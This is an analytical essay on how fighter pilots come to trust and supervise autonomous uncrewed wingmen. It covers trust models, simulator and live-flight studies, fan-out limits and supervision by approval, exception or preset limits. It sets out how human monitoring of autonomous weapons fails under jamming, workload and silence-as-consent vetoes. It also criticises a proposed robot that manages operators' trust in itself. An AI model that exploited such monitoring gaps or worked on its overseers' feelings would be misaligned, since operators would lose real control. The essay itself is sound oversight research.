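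Suppose a pilot starts with *a* = *b* = 2, a success adds 1 to *a*, and a failure adds 3 to *b*. These weights are illustrative.

| Stage | *a* | *b* | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first task | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| After ten successes | 12 | 2 | 0.86 |
| After one failure | 12 | 5 | 0.71 |
| After 18 further successes | 30 | 5 | 0.86 |

The pilot needs 18 successes to make up for one failure because trust depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*. The failure multiplied *b* by two and a half, so *a* has to grow by the same factor, from 12 to 30.

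A long record makes trust slow to change in either direction, so the same failure lowers a more experienced pilot's trust less but takes longer to repair. After a hundred successes, trust stands at 0.98, and one failure lowers it only to 0.95, but the pilot then needs 153 more successes to return to 0.98.

An operator's initial scepticism matters less as successes accumulate. A pilot who begins at *a* = 2 and *b* = 6 has a trust of 0.25. Ten successes raise it to 0.67, compared with the other pilot's 0.86. After a hundred successes, the sceptical pilot's trust is 0.94 and the other's is 0.98.

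If the machine succeeds with a constant probability *r*, trust eventually settles at a fixed value. Writing *s* for the weight of a success and *f* for the weight of a failure, that value is

*r* × *s* / (*r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *f*)

With the weights above, trust in a machine that is right 90% of the time settles at 0.75. Only equal weights would bring it to 0.90. If we read the score as the pilot's estimate of the machine's reliability, the pilot will keep undertrusting the machine however long they fly together. A single trust score doesn't separate estimating how often the machine fails from deciding what to delegate to it. Giving failures more weight makes sense in deciding what to delegate when a failure does more harm than a success does good, but it doesn't make sense in estimating how often failures happen.

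Guo and Yang tested their model on data from 39 people who had run a simulated surveillance mission with four drones. The participants steered the drones with a joystick and looked for threats in the drones' pictures, but could see only one of the two displays at a time. An automatic detector that was right 70, 80 or 90% of the time helped them find the threats. The participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. Given the first ten ratings and every tenth one after that, the model predicted trust with a typical error of 0.072, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. Guo and Yang restricted all three models to the drones' performance history, although the older two could also have used other behaviour.

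Failures had more weight than successes for most participants, but Guo and Yang show the fitted weights only in a chart. The weights of 20 and 50 in their paper are only an example. The meta-analysis that Kalluri cites found an asymmetry of about 1.5. If a failure in the illustration had 1.5 times the weight of a success, trust would fall from 0.86 to 0.77, and nine successes would restore it. This comparison is rough because the meta-analysis may define asymmetry differently from the model.

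Some people don't fit the model at all. Guo and Yang sorted the participants into "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust moved roughly as the model predicts, "oscillators", whose trust swung widely, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low. Four of the 39 participants almost always reported very low trust. More successful flights would presumably do little to raise such a pilot's trust.

The Beta model also keeps a failure from the first week in *b* at its full weight, and the order of events doesn't affect the final score. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, propose a model in which past events can lose influence over time. It calculates the next value of trust from the present value, the machine's latest performance and a term for the environment, with different coefficients for good and bad performance. They collected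 data from 51 people who supervised a simulated robot formation searching for 30 survivors in a square 50 km across. The participants chose how widely to spread the formation, which searched faster when spread out but detected survivors better when close together. It seems plausible that old events lose influence over a pilot's career, but neither experiment lasted long enough to test this.

### How researchers measure trust

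The most common way to measure trust is to ask operators about it. One standard questionnaire, by Schaefer, has a 14-item short version that people usually fill in before or after a task. Webb and Hunt point out that people interpret the words in such questionnaires differently and have different ideas of what a robot is. They also rule out pop-up questions during dangerous missions because they would be unwelcome. Scielzo and Lin put a five-point trust scale on the pilot's tablet during simulated missions. The scale blinked if the pilot hadn't used it for 45 seconds.

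Researchers can count how often people check or override the machine, but strictly this measures reliance, not trust. Webb and Hunt describe an unusual measure from an experiment in which 22 people each worked with two wheeled robots in a test area of about 200 square metres. Changes in participants' trust correlated with how closely they moved in step with the robot they used most. After the experimenters deliberately interrupted communications with the robots, one participant said, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust." Measuring movement in step is unlikely to help with aircraft that fly many miles from the pilot.

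The third approach is to record heart rate, sweating, brain activity or eye movements. These signals need no effort from the pilot, but they have causes other than trust. A pilot's heart rate also rises when a missile is coming, and a pilot may look at a drone's display for a long time out of distrust or because something interesting is on it. Scielzo and Lin lost much of their data because the metal shell of their simulator blocked the signal from the wristbands. In the remaining data, pilots' heart rates showed a statistically significant difference around the moments when they learned whether a decision had been right, but it was tiny compared with the ordinary variation.

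Trust can appear related to performance on one measure but not on another. In Scielzo and Lin's study, the ratings on the tablet and a questionnaire after each mission had a correlation of 0.59, so they shared only about a third of their variation. Higher questionnaire scores were associated with identifying targets more accurately (a correlation of 0.41) and following the system's recommendations more often (0.48). The tablet ratings had no significant relationship with either. Scielzo and Lin write in their discussion that both measures were related to performance, but their results don't support this. The questionnaire's correlations are also hard to interpret, since good recommendations would raise both trust and performance.

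### Pilots in simulators

The same study is one of the few to put pilots in roughly the position of the pilot with four aircraft. Participants sat in an F-16 simulator and used a tablet to direct four uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defences. Each mission had five suspected radar sites, some of them decoys. The aircraft combined their sensor readings into a confidence score for each site, and under the rules participants were to treat a score above 80% as a recommendation to attack. They could also check the score against each aircraft's data. After each decision, they learned whether they had been right.

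The accuracy of the scores varied across four missions. It was good throughout one and bad throughout another. In a third, it was good for the first three scores and bad for the last two, and in the fourth, it was bad for the first three and good for the last two. (A table in the paper gives a different schedule for two of the missions, but the results fit only the one in the text.) Average trust on the five-point scale was 3.82 in the two missions that began well and 2.37 in the two that began badly.

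Scielzo and Lin conclude that early accuracy anchors trust, because a later change in accuracy made no significant difference. The Beta model cannot represent such an effect, because its result does not depend on the order of events. The evidence for anchoring is limited, though. The first three of the five recommendations are also the majority, so they may have mattered because of their number rather than their position, and with 28 participants a real difference could easily fail to reach significance. A better test would give every participant the same number of good and bad recommendations, vary the order between participants, and compare their trust at the end.

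A different problem arises when only one aircraft in a group makes mistakes. Mator and Piper cite a 2009 study by Keller and Rice in which errors by an unreliable aid lowered people's trust in reliable aids next to it. Researchers call this the contagion or pull-down effect. If fighter pilots were prone to it, one unreliable drone could lead them to neglect three reliable ones.

Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and four colleagues, including Mator, tested the pull-down effect with thirteen experienced fighter pilots, some of them retired. Dolan (2024) reports on their journal paper, *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?*, in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*. Each pilot flew six scenarios with four drones in an immersive cockpit simulator. In four of the scenarios, one drone lagged behind the formation and then corrected itself. The pilot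 had 20 seconds to report the error before an air battle manager pointed it out over the headset. At the end of each scenario, the pilot chose one drone to strike an important ground target, then rated trust and workload.

The pilots did not trust the reliable drones significantly less when another drone had made an error. The unreliable drone took more mental effort than the others, and pilots who trusted a drone more reported less workload with it. To help pilots tell the drones apart, the researchers also gave some groups of drones two different names, "SNAKE" and "LION", with a suggested difference in capability, but this had no detectable effect. Lyons told Dolan that the sample was small and that others need to replicate the result.

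The error was also mild. A drone that lags and catches up is a nuisance, but one that locks on to an airliner would probably affect a pilot's view of the whole group. Pilots who judge each aircraft separately are well calibrated only when faults in one aircraft are independent of faults in the others. Engine damage in one aircraft is no evidence about the other three. But if all four run the same software, a fault in the identification software probably affects them all, so it may be right for a pilot's trust in one aircraft to affect trust in the rest.

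### Pilots in the air

Pilots have flown for years with the automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground, pulls it up, and hands control back. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016) draws on test pilots to identify the qualities of the system that can increase trust. It also discusses the "nuisance budget", which concerns how often the system may intervene unnecessarily. Most pilots will never experience a real rescue, but they will notice an unnecessary one. In the Beta model, almost all the evidence they could add from their own experience would therefore count as failures. Their trust must come largely from the system's easily understood purpose and from reports of pilots it has saved.

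The US research agency DARPA made trust a central aim of its Air Combat Evolution programme, which uses dogfights (close-range air combat) to test software that flies fighter aircraft. The programme set out to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict" pilots' trust, according to DARPA's *ACE*. The University of Iowa took part, and according to Corridor Business Journal's *UI flight expert briefs DARPA on AI in aerial combat*, the question is whether pilots trust the AI or take back the controls.

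Schnell, one of the Iowa researchers, also worked on a closely related experiment in real aircraft, reported in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022). In nine live-flight scenarios, nine pilots carried out a mission-management task while an autonomous agent controlled their own aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers recorded how often the pilots disengaged the agent, how often they looked to check on it, and how hard they were working, and validated these indicators against conventional trust ratings. They acknowledge that they had yet to classify the measured trust as appropriate, too high or too low.

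That classification is the hard part. According to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*, the contractor SoarTech led the first phase of the programme's work on trust, which modelled pilots' trust from their physiology and their interactions with the system. The next step was to compare that trust with what the software could do. In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) tested a system that guides a pilot's attention between the autonomy and other tasks. Air Combat Evolution partly funded the work. With the system on, pilots performed better, reported more trust and had less mental work. However, the autonomy only appeared to control the aircraft in these flights. More trust is also an improvement only if the pilots had too little before.

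The programme's best-known flights used the X-62A, a modified F-16 that software can fly. Safety pilots aboard could switch the AI off, but never had to during the dogfights, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. This is weak evidence that the pilots trusted the AI's tactics, because a safety pilot intervenes to prevent an accident and may tolerate poor tactics as long as the aircraft is safe. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that officials declined to give the AI's record of wins and losses, citing national security, so outsiders can't tell how much trust the AI deserved as a fighter pilot.

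Serving aviators want to fly alongside uncrewed aircraft. Mark Jbeily, a Navy lieutenant commander who teaches strike-fighter tactics, made this case in TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen* in 2025. He said that pilots' wings are "a sign of trust" because they show that someone has completed a known course of training and will behave predictably. He wanted pilots to have similar insight into uncrewed aircraft, including a thorough debrief on why an aircraft acted as it did. Training would have to include simulation, since the aircraft may be hundreds of miles from the pilot in combat, but he insisted on "some element of live flight". A speaker on the Air & Space Forces Association panel *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* also called human trust important as the service moves to autonomous platforms.

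Jbeily compared this with the Navy's practice of having pilots fire a real missile at a target drone before they need to do it in war. The comparison works for pilots' comfort, but a few live flights can't establish how reliable an aircraft is. An aircraft that makes a serious error once in a hundred sorties has about a 90% chance of completing ten without one. A simulator can show pilots many more errors, but only the kinds its designers thought to include.

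### Repairing trust, or needing less of it

Researchers have tested whether apologies, denials, explanations and promises from a machine can restore trust after an error. These methods are mostly borrowed from studies of human relationships. Webb and Hunt report that the results are mixed and that no method has proved best. Apologies work better soon after the error, and explanations work less well when the error is severe. Kalluri cites work by Esterwood and Robert in which none of the four methods fully restored a robot's perceived trustworthiness after three violations of trust. Apologies also seem to work better on people who think the robot can feel emotion, so they are less promising for a missile-carrying drone.

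An explanation is useful to a pilot because it can limit the loss of trust to the part that failed. If the aircraft reports that it missed a fighter because its radar had overheated, the pilot can distrust the radar until it cools and keep trusting the aircraft to navigate. But the explanation has to be true, because a plausible false one would restore the pilot's trust without making the next miss less likely.

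Webb and Hunt think that research has focused too much on repairing trust. Their alternative is "trust satisficing", from the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling on something good enough. Trust needs only to reach the level that the current task requires, and that level changes during a mission. When trust is too low, a team can either raise it or reduce how much the task requires, usually by giving a person more control. When trust is too high for what the machine can do, the team should lower it, for example by warning the operator about the machine's limits.

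In the earlier illustration, one failure left the pilot's trust at 0.71. Suppose that letting the aircraft identify targets alone requires trust of 0.80. The pilot would need eight more successes to reach that level, and may not have time for them. Taking over the identifications solves the problem immediately but gives the pilot more work. In Webb and Hunt's example, an unreliable drone near civilians should hand control to a person, while a slow rover mapping an empty building can be left alone.

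Under the proposed framework, each robot would keep one estimate of how far it trusts its teammates and another of how far they trust it. It would infer their trust from signs such as closer monitoring, manual overrides and frustrated remarks, and might try to repair that trust when it fell. This is troubling, because a robot that is overridden for repeated mistakes should make fewer of them rather than work on the operator's feelings. Dampening is meant to guard against excessive trust, but a robot can warn people about its limits only if it knows them. Lowering the trust required is safer, because it doesn't depend on changing the operator's mind. The framework as a whole is still an outline that nobody has tested in a complete mission.

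### New software and real combat

The Beta model assumes that the machine's ability stays the same, and Guo and Yang leave machines that learn and improve to further research. Uncrewed aircraft will break this assumption every time their software changes. The pilot at the end of the illustration has *a* = 30, *b* = 5 and a trust of 0.86. If all of that experience carries over to a new version, one failure lowers trust only to 0.79. If none of it does, trust returns to 0.50 and the pilot checks everything, even though most of the software may be the same.

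A sensible pilot might keep the opinion but hold it less firmly. Dividing both totals by five gives *a* = 6 and *b* = 1, which leaves trust at 0.86, but one failure now lowers it to 0.60. How far to reduce the totals should depend on what the engineers changed, which the pilot can't judge from the cockpit. The Naval Institute article proposes that specialists review and approve new versions before deployment, and that an AI be certified for a particular combination of software, aircraft and mission. The pilot's trust in a new version would then depend largely on trust in those specialists.

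It is not known whether pilots adjust in this way, since no published study seems to follow their trust from one software version to the next. In the nearest evidence, Scielzo and Lin observed that trust in one mission had little effect on trust in the next. They suggest that this was because accuracy kept changing, and that trust would carry over more from a system that was consistently good or bad. Operational software should be consistently good, so pilots may well carry over more trust than a new version warrants.

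The same problem is more serious in combat, because an enemy will try to make the aircraft fail. Suppose a pilot has seen the aircraft perform 200 peacetime tasks with two failures, which puts the pilot's trust at 0.96. In war, jamming and decoys reduce the aircraft's reliability to 70%, and it fails three of its first ten tasks. This pilot's trust falls only to 0.92. A newcomer who started at 0.50 and saw only those ten tasks would be at 0.45, close to the 0.44 at which trust in a machine this reliable eventually settles. In this model, a good peacetime record delays the pilot's recognition that conditions have changed.

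Real pilots know that a war differs from an exercise, and probably wouldn't count the two together. A little evidence suggests that they take the opponent into account. In *Measuring Perceived Agent Appropriateness in a Live-Flight Human-Autonomy Teaming Scenario* (2024), six students at the Air Force's Test Pilot School took part in live dogfights in which an agent directed a human pilot against opponents of low, medium and high difficulty. Their ratings of how appropriately the agent behaved varied with the opponent's difficulty. But the group was small and unusual, and the students rated behaviour they had observed rather than predicting how the agent would do against a new enemy.

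The Naval Institute article recommends that aviators gain trust and experience with the AI before they use it in a hostile environment. That experience would be relevant only if the exercises included heavy jamming and deception, and if the aircraft failed in them often enough for pilots to learn which conditions cause the failures.

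## How much supervision one operator can give

Supervision takes time and attention, which are both scarce in a cockpit, so a pilot may know which aircraft needs checking and still have no time to check it.

To stop an error, the pilot has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do, and get an order to the aircraft in time. Suppose one of the missile-carrying aircraft turns towards an airliner, and the pilot has a 0.8 probability of noticing the turn. If each earlier step succeeds, the probability is 0.9 for recognising the airliner, 0.9 for making the right decision, and 0.8 for getting the order through in time. The probability of completing all four steps is the product of these numbers, about 0.52. The figures are invented, but they show how a pilot who is good at every step may still catch only about half of the errors.

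Combat makes each step harder. A pilot who is evading a missile may not notice the turn. Researchers use the term "situation awareness" for perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, found that situation awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose among people using unmanned vehicles for an inspection task.

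An autonomous aircraft's behaviour is also harder to interpret once the operator has noticed it. Search (2026), the first Air Force pilot to operate a CCA, explains in *A Rulebook for Surprises* that crews traditionally treat surprising behaviour as a malfunction, but an autonomous aircraft may have found a good solution that the pilot hadn't thought of. The Air Force has no guidance that teaches operators to tell the two apart. So even a pilot who immediately notices an unexpected turn may spend several seconds wondering whether it is a malfunction or a good solution.

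Jamming the link affects the last step, getting the order through. If it cuts the chance of success at that step from 0.8 to 0.3, the pilot catches only 19% of errors, however alert they are. Speed can have the same effect, because if an aircraft fires five seconds after identifying a target, the pilot has no time for a ten-second check. Making the aircraft wait for approval before each shot solves this for weapons, but an aircraft that waited for approval of every turn would soon be shot down in a dogfight.

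### Fan-out

Researchers call the number of machines that one person can operate at once *fan-out*, a term that Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, applied to teams of robots. The usual formula is:

number of machines = neglect time / interaction time + 1

*Neglect time* is how long the operator can ignore a machine before its performance drops below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* is how long the operator needs to bring it back up. Suppose each uncrewed aircraft can go 60 seconds without attention and then needs 15 seconds of it. This is longer than the ten-second check in the earlier example because the pilot also has to choose an order and send it. While the first aircraft flies unattended for 60 seconds, the pilot can attend to four others, so one pilot can handle five in total.

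Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, note that the formula assumes machines ask for help one at a time and get it instantly, the operator is never idle while a machine needs attention, and the operator always attends to the right machine. They point out that these assumptions can't hold. People can switch quickly between difficult problems but can solve only one at a time, so machines have to wait.

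Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore add waiting time to interaction time:

number of machines = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

An aircraft may wait because the pilot is busy with another one, or because the pilot hasn't noticed that it needs help. With 15 seconds of waiting, the pilot can handle three aircraft instead of five. If enemy jamming then makes the aircraft need attention after 30 seconds instead of 60, the pilot can handle only two. All the times in the table are illustrative.

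| Conditions | Neglect time | Interaction time | Waiting time | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No waiting | 60 s | 15 s | 0 s | 5 |
| Some waiting | 60 s | 15 s | 15 s | 3 |
| Some waiting, under jamming | 30 s | 15 s | 15 s | 2 |

Cummings and Mitchell intend the result as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many machines a person will actually manage. The formula is also fairly rough. While one aircraft waits, the pilot is usefully working on another, so the added seconds are partly a penalty for slow service rather than time the pilot has lost. Waiting time also depends on the number of aircraft, so a time measured with five would be too long for a pilot with only three. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, found that machines wait longer for attention when their operator is busier, and their simulation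 made more accurate predictions once they included this relationship.

Another problem is that the formula assumes the operator is busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance worsened significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Applying that ceiling to the first row of the table reduces five aircraft to 3.5, or three in practice. The pilot must also fly the fighter. If that takes 30% of the pilot's time, the 40% left under the ceiling is enough for only two aircraft, even with no waiting. Two is also the reported American planning ratio, but the times here are invented, so the match is not evidence that the ratio is right.

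The four aircraft in the running example don't all need the same amount of attention. Each takes up a share of the pilot's time equal to its interaction time divided by the sum of its neglect and interaction times. Suppose the two forward aircraft need 15 seconds of attention after every 30 seconds of neglect, while the two in the rear need 15 seconds after every two minutes. Each forward aircraft then takes up a third of the pilot's time, and each rear one takes up a ninth, for a total of 89%. Moving one aircraft from the front to the rear would lower the total to 67%, so the aircraft's tasks can matter as much as their number. In simulations, Nehme and Cummings similarly found that whether a mixed team did better than a uniform one depended heavily on how busy it kept the operator.

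### What operators have managed

Cummings and Mitchell write that operators in earlier simulations controlled one to 12 aircraft, or one to eight ground vehicles, depending on how much the machines did by themselves. Search gives a wider range. Asked how many drones he can fly at once, he says one if he is landing it with a joystick, and potentially hundreds if they are patrolling fixed areas. The number of vehicles alone is therefore almost meaningless as a measure of what people can do.

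For their own experiment, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people supervise four simulated aircraft attacking enemy air defences. Nine were officer cadets or serving officers, and nine had some flying experience. The aircraft started with routes and targets already planned, and the participants had to change the plans when something unexpected happened, such as a new threat area appearing. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven such events and one with 13.

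The software gave four groups different amounts of help. One group had a table of times, and another had the same information as a graphical timeline. For a third group, the software also highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. For the last group, it armed and fired the weapons itself when the conditions were met, unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

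Problems that operators hadn't noticed caused most of the waiting, 63% in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. Waits caused by unnoticed problems averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds while an operator was working on a problem and 35 seconds in a queue. Including all the waits lowered the number of aircraft that the formula allowed by 36% to 67%. The reduction was 36% even for the group with the veto, whose software did the most.

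The group with scheduling advice had particular trouble because they became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they stopped noticing other problems. The resulting queues were longest when there was the most replanning to do. A pilot could make the same mistake with any display that always shows something else to improve.

Each group had only three people, so the differences between groups are uncertain, as Cummings and Mitchell acknowledge. They recorded an unnoticed problem whenever an aircraft needed help and the operator was doing nothing, judging by mouse clicks and other logged actions. Someone who was thinking about the problem without clicking would presumably count as unaware of it. Still, the participants only had to supervise and answer occasional questions from a simulated commander. A pilot who also had to fly and fight would probably miss more.

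More capable machines can make supervisors less aware of the situation. In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews* (2024), people worked with an automated pilot on a simulated reconnaissance mission. One version followed waypoints and relied on the person to keep it away from enemy ships. The other avoided the ships by itself, which led to less damage but longer missions. On a question testing situation awareness, 70.3% of participants passed with the simpler version and 44.4% with the more capable one.

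If we treat these pass rates as rates of catching errors, which is a stretch, then a machine that makes half as many errors may leave almost as many uncaught. Suppose the simpler autopilot makes 40 errors in a thousand decisions and the better one makes 20. People would miss about 12 of the simpler autopilot's errors and 11 of the better one's. In the actual experiment, the more capable autopilot still protected the aircraft better, so it was worth having, but the person supervising it may catch a smaller share of its remaining errors.

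In their F-16 simulator study of pilots directing CCA, described earlier, Scielzo and Lin could not cleanly separate the effect of workload from the effect of bad advice. Two of the four missions included an extra task, in which fishing boats turned hostile and the pilot had to stay out of their detection range. The mission with accurate recommendations throughout included this task, but the mission with inaccurate ones throughout did not.

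### Long watches

A supervisor can also have too little to do. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why British radar operators missed more signals late in a watch. His volunteers watched a pointer that moved around a dial in equal jumps and reported the occasional double jump. They missed more double jumps as the two-hour session went on, and much of the increase came in the first half hour. Psychologists call this fall in detection the *vigilance decrement*. Some attribute it to the mental effort of continuous watching and others to boredom, which lets the mind wander.

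Reliable machines can make operators complacent, though complacency has other causes too. If an aircraft misidentifies one target in a thousand and the pilot checks a hundred identifications a day, the pilot will see an error about once every ten days. After a week without one, the pilot can naturally start to glance at the screen without examining it, and such habits gradually turn into complacency.

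The vigilance decrement probably matters more to someone on the ground or aboard a tanker who watches aircraft patrol for hours than to a pilot in the middle of a fight, who is unlikely to be bored. Cummings and Mitchell note that boredom can lower situation awareness just as overload can, but their half-hour sessions were too short to show much about long watches. Operators on the ground can relieve one another every half hour, but nobody can take over from the pilot of a single-seat fighter, so a quiet flight out may leave the pilot less alert when the enemy appears.

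### How often to look

A pilot who cannot watch continuously has to choose how long to wait between looks. *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (Sheridan, 1970) treats this as an optimization problem. The supervisor reads the state of a process, resets the controls using the best information available, and then leaves the process alone for a while. Before each reading, the supervisor can work out how they would respond to each possible result and how much they would gain from knowing it. The best interval gives the greatest benefit after subtracting a penalty for the readings.

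A simpler version than Sheridan's shows how the answer behaves. Let *c* be the cost of a look, *λ* the number of errors that arise per minute, and *h* the harm that an uncorrected error does per minute. If the pilot looks every *T* minutes and corrects whatever is wrong, an error lasts *T*/2 minutes on average, so the total cost per minute is

*c*/*T* + *λ* × *h* × *T*/2

This is lowest when *T* is the square root of 2*c*/(*λh*). With illustrative values of 5 for *c*, 0.02 for *λ* and 20 for *h*, the pilot should look every five minutes. If jamming makes errors four times as frequent, the best interval halves to two and a half minutes, rather than falling to a quarter, because looking more often has drawbacks too.

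People don't necessarily choose the best interval between checks. In *Supervisory sampling and control*, Sheridan and Rouse (1972) asked participants to predict a randomly varying signal, with a penalty for each reading and each wrong prediction. Participants tended to avoid long intervals even when they were best. This was a laboratory task without aircraft or danger, so I wouldn't assume that pilots also look too often. But the result is a reason to doubt that human supervisors always err by neglecting their machines.

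Nehme and Cummings call constant interference "micro-management" and stepping in only when necessary "macro-management". Most operators will fall somewhere between the two, and some Chinese military writers think they should. When several aircraft need help at once, the pilot must also decide which to help first. Taking them as they come is simple, but an aircraft that is carrying missiles and about to leave its area should come before one whose radar picture has been fuzzy for a minute. Every switch also takes time, because the pilot has to recall what the next aircraft was doing.

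The square-root rule works for an aircraft that gradually drifts out of its area, because a late correction still helps, but it doesn't work for a missile launch. Suppose a wrong shot becomes visible ten seconds before it happens and the pilot checks each aircraft once a minute. The pilot has only a one in six chance of seeing the error in time. To catch every error, the pilot would have to check each aircraft every ten seconds, which is impossible with four aircraft if each check takes ten seconds. The aircraft therefore has to alert the pilot before it fires, or wait for approval.

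### When watching pays

The earlier rule for when a look is worthwhile comes from comparing two expected losses. Without supervision, the expected loss is the error probability *p* times the loss *L*. With it, the supervisor catches a share *q* of the errors at a cost in attention of *c*, so the expected loss is *p* × (1 − *q*) × *L* + *c*. Watching pays when the second amount is smaller, which happens when

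*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

In an illustrative case, the error probability is 0.02, the catch rate is 0.5, the loss from an uncaught error is 1,000 and the attention cost is 5. Watching prevents an average loss of 10, which exceeds the attention cost, so it is worthwhile. If the catch rate falls to 0.2, watching prevents an average loss of only 4 and is no longer worthwhile. The break-even catch rate is 0.25. The catch rates in the airliner example were close to 0.5 before jamming and 0.2 after it, so watching the same aircraft can stop being worthwhile within minutes.

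When watching the aircraft is no longer worthwhile, the pilot may do better to keep the task than to delegate it unwatched. With these numbers, delegating without watching has an expected loss of 20, while delegating and watching has an expected loss of 15 at the higher catch rate and 21 at the lower rate of 0.2. If the task is worth 18 to the mission, the pilot should delegate it and watch at the higher rate, but shouldn't delegate it at the lower rate, because both options lose more than the task is worth. This is easy to miss if one decides to delegate before considering supervision.

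In battle the quantities also tend to change together, mostly for the worse. Jamming raises *p* and lowers *q*. An approaching enemy fighter raises *c*, which depends on what the pilot fails to see or do elsewhere while looking at one thing. On a quiet patrol *c* may be almost nothing, but a few minutes later ten seconds of attention may be worth more than the uncrewed aircraft.

The rule leaves out the harm a supervisor can do by overriding an aircraft that was right. Search raises the concern that pilots will do this when the aircraft's behaviour surprises them. The expected loss from these mistakes should be added to *c*. Suppose a look leads the pilot to override a correct action 1% of the time, with a loss of 200 each time. This adds about 2, and watching is still worthwhile, with a benefit of 10 against a total of 7. At 5% it adds almost 10, and the pilot would do better not to look.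 This matters a great deal with very reliable machines, since nearly all the actions the pilot could override are correct.

Anything that tells a pilot when to look can raise the catch rate while reducing the attention needed. Smith and Schnell tested such an aid, the attention-guiding system described earlier, in their January 2026 study. They expect pilots to let an autopilot manoeuvre the fighter while they manage other parts of the battle, dividing their attention between the two. Their participants therefore did non-flying tasks connected with the fight during the combat manoeuvres. They recorded the pilots' gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust in the autonomy.

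The better performance, higher trust and lower workload with the system on are encouraging, particularly because live manoeuvres put a physical strain on pilots that a desktop simulation doesn't. However, none of these results measures how often a pilot would catch an autopilot error. Pilots could do better at other tasks simply by watching the autopilot less, which would be good only if it needed less watching. The study also covered only one aircraft, with the pilot on board. A pilot can feel that aircraft turn too sharply, but would have to rely on a display to notice the same problem in four others many miles away.

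### Every act, exceptions, or limits set in advance

A pilot can supervise an autonomous aircraft by approving each action, by intervening only when necessary, or by setting limits in advance. Setting limits is strictly a form of control rather than monitoring, but it determines how much monitoring the pilot still has to do.

| Method | Work for the pilot in flight | Needs a radio link | Typical failure |
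|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every act | Grows with the number of decisions | Yes | The aircraft waits, or the pilot approves without looking |
| Supervising by exception | Grows with the number of alerts | Yes | The aircraft doesn't recognise its own error |
| Limits set in advance | Small, unless the limits need changing | No | An action within the limits is wrong for an unforeseen reason |

Approving every act soon becomes impossible. If each of the four aircraft makes three decisions a minute and the pilot needs ten seconds for each, every minute of flight requires two minutes of the pilot's attention. This method is practical only for rare and serious actions, such as releasing a missile.

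Supervision by exception, in which the pilot reviews only the decisions that software flags, takes much less time than reviewing every decision. Suppose an aircraft makes 1,000 decisions, of which 20 are wrong, and the software flags 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. The pilot gets 67 alerts, 18 of them for real errors. At 15 seconds each, the alerts take about 17 minutes to review, compared with more than four hours for all 1,000 decisions. But the pilot never sees the other two errors, which are likely to be cases in which the aircraft's system gave a wrong answer a high confidence rating, such as identifying an airliner as a bomber.

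The veto in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment was a different kind of supervision by exception. The software announced every arming and firing, not just the doubtful ones, and went ahead unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Treating silence as consent is dangerous when a pilot may be silent because of workload or jamming. Designers can make the software treat silence as refusal instead, but the pilot then has to go back to approving every shot.

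Silence from the aircraft is ambiguous as well. Williams and colleagues, whose model of trust appeared earlier, describe a system that reports only when its status has changed noticeably since the last report. They value this because it reduces the burden of communication. In combat, though, a pilot who hears nothing can't tell whether the aircraft has nothing to report or the enemy has cut the link. A short signal at regular intervals would let the pilot tell the difference, although an enemy might detect it.

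Limits set in advance still work when the link fails. An air force can restrict where an aircraft may fly or fire, how long its permission lasts, and which types of target it may attack. Each restriction depends on the equipment that enforces it. An area limit requires accurate navigation, which an enemy can disrupt by jamming or faking satellite signals. A time limit requires little more than a clock. A target limit is the most vulnerable to misidentification, since an order to attack only bombers doesn't protect an airliner that the aircraft has classified as a bomber.

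Search's experience suggests that even keeping an aircraft inside an area is not trivial for autonomy software. On the first live flight in which the software controlled one of these aircraft, it had to hold an altitude and a speed within a defined area of the map and work out for itself which way to turn. When it made an inappropriate turn, Search commanded it to a preplanned heading to reduce the risk of a collision. He also imagines a patrol that loses one corner of its area. A human pilot would hardly notice the difference, but the software may cut across the area instead of following the boundary, because that covers more ground.

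Limits reduce the amount of supervision needed without removing it. In the fan-out formula, they lengthen neglect time, because an aircraft that can't leave its area or fire without permission can do less harm while nobody is watching it. But limits don't adapt when circumstances change unless somebody changes them. Narrow limits need changing often, which uses the attention they were meant to save, while wide limits can stay as they are but permit more mistakes.

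Search writes that a pilot intercepting an enemy fighter at maximum speed may have time for only one command every five minutes. If the pilot is supervising four aircraft, each gets one command every twenty minutes, and at 900 km/h it flies 300 km in that time. Search wants the Air Force to rate a task as harder for the aircraft when the pilot has less time for commands than the task requires. Suppose each aircraft may act alone for ten minutes before the pilot has to renew its permission with a command. In ordinary flight, renewing all four permissions takes one minute in every ten. During the intercept, the pilot can renew only two every ten minutes, and the other two aircraft have to break off or circle somewhere safe until the pilot is free.

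## What goes wrong with too much trust and with too little

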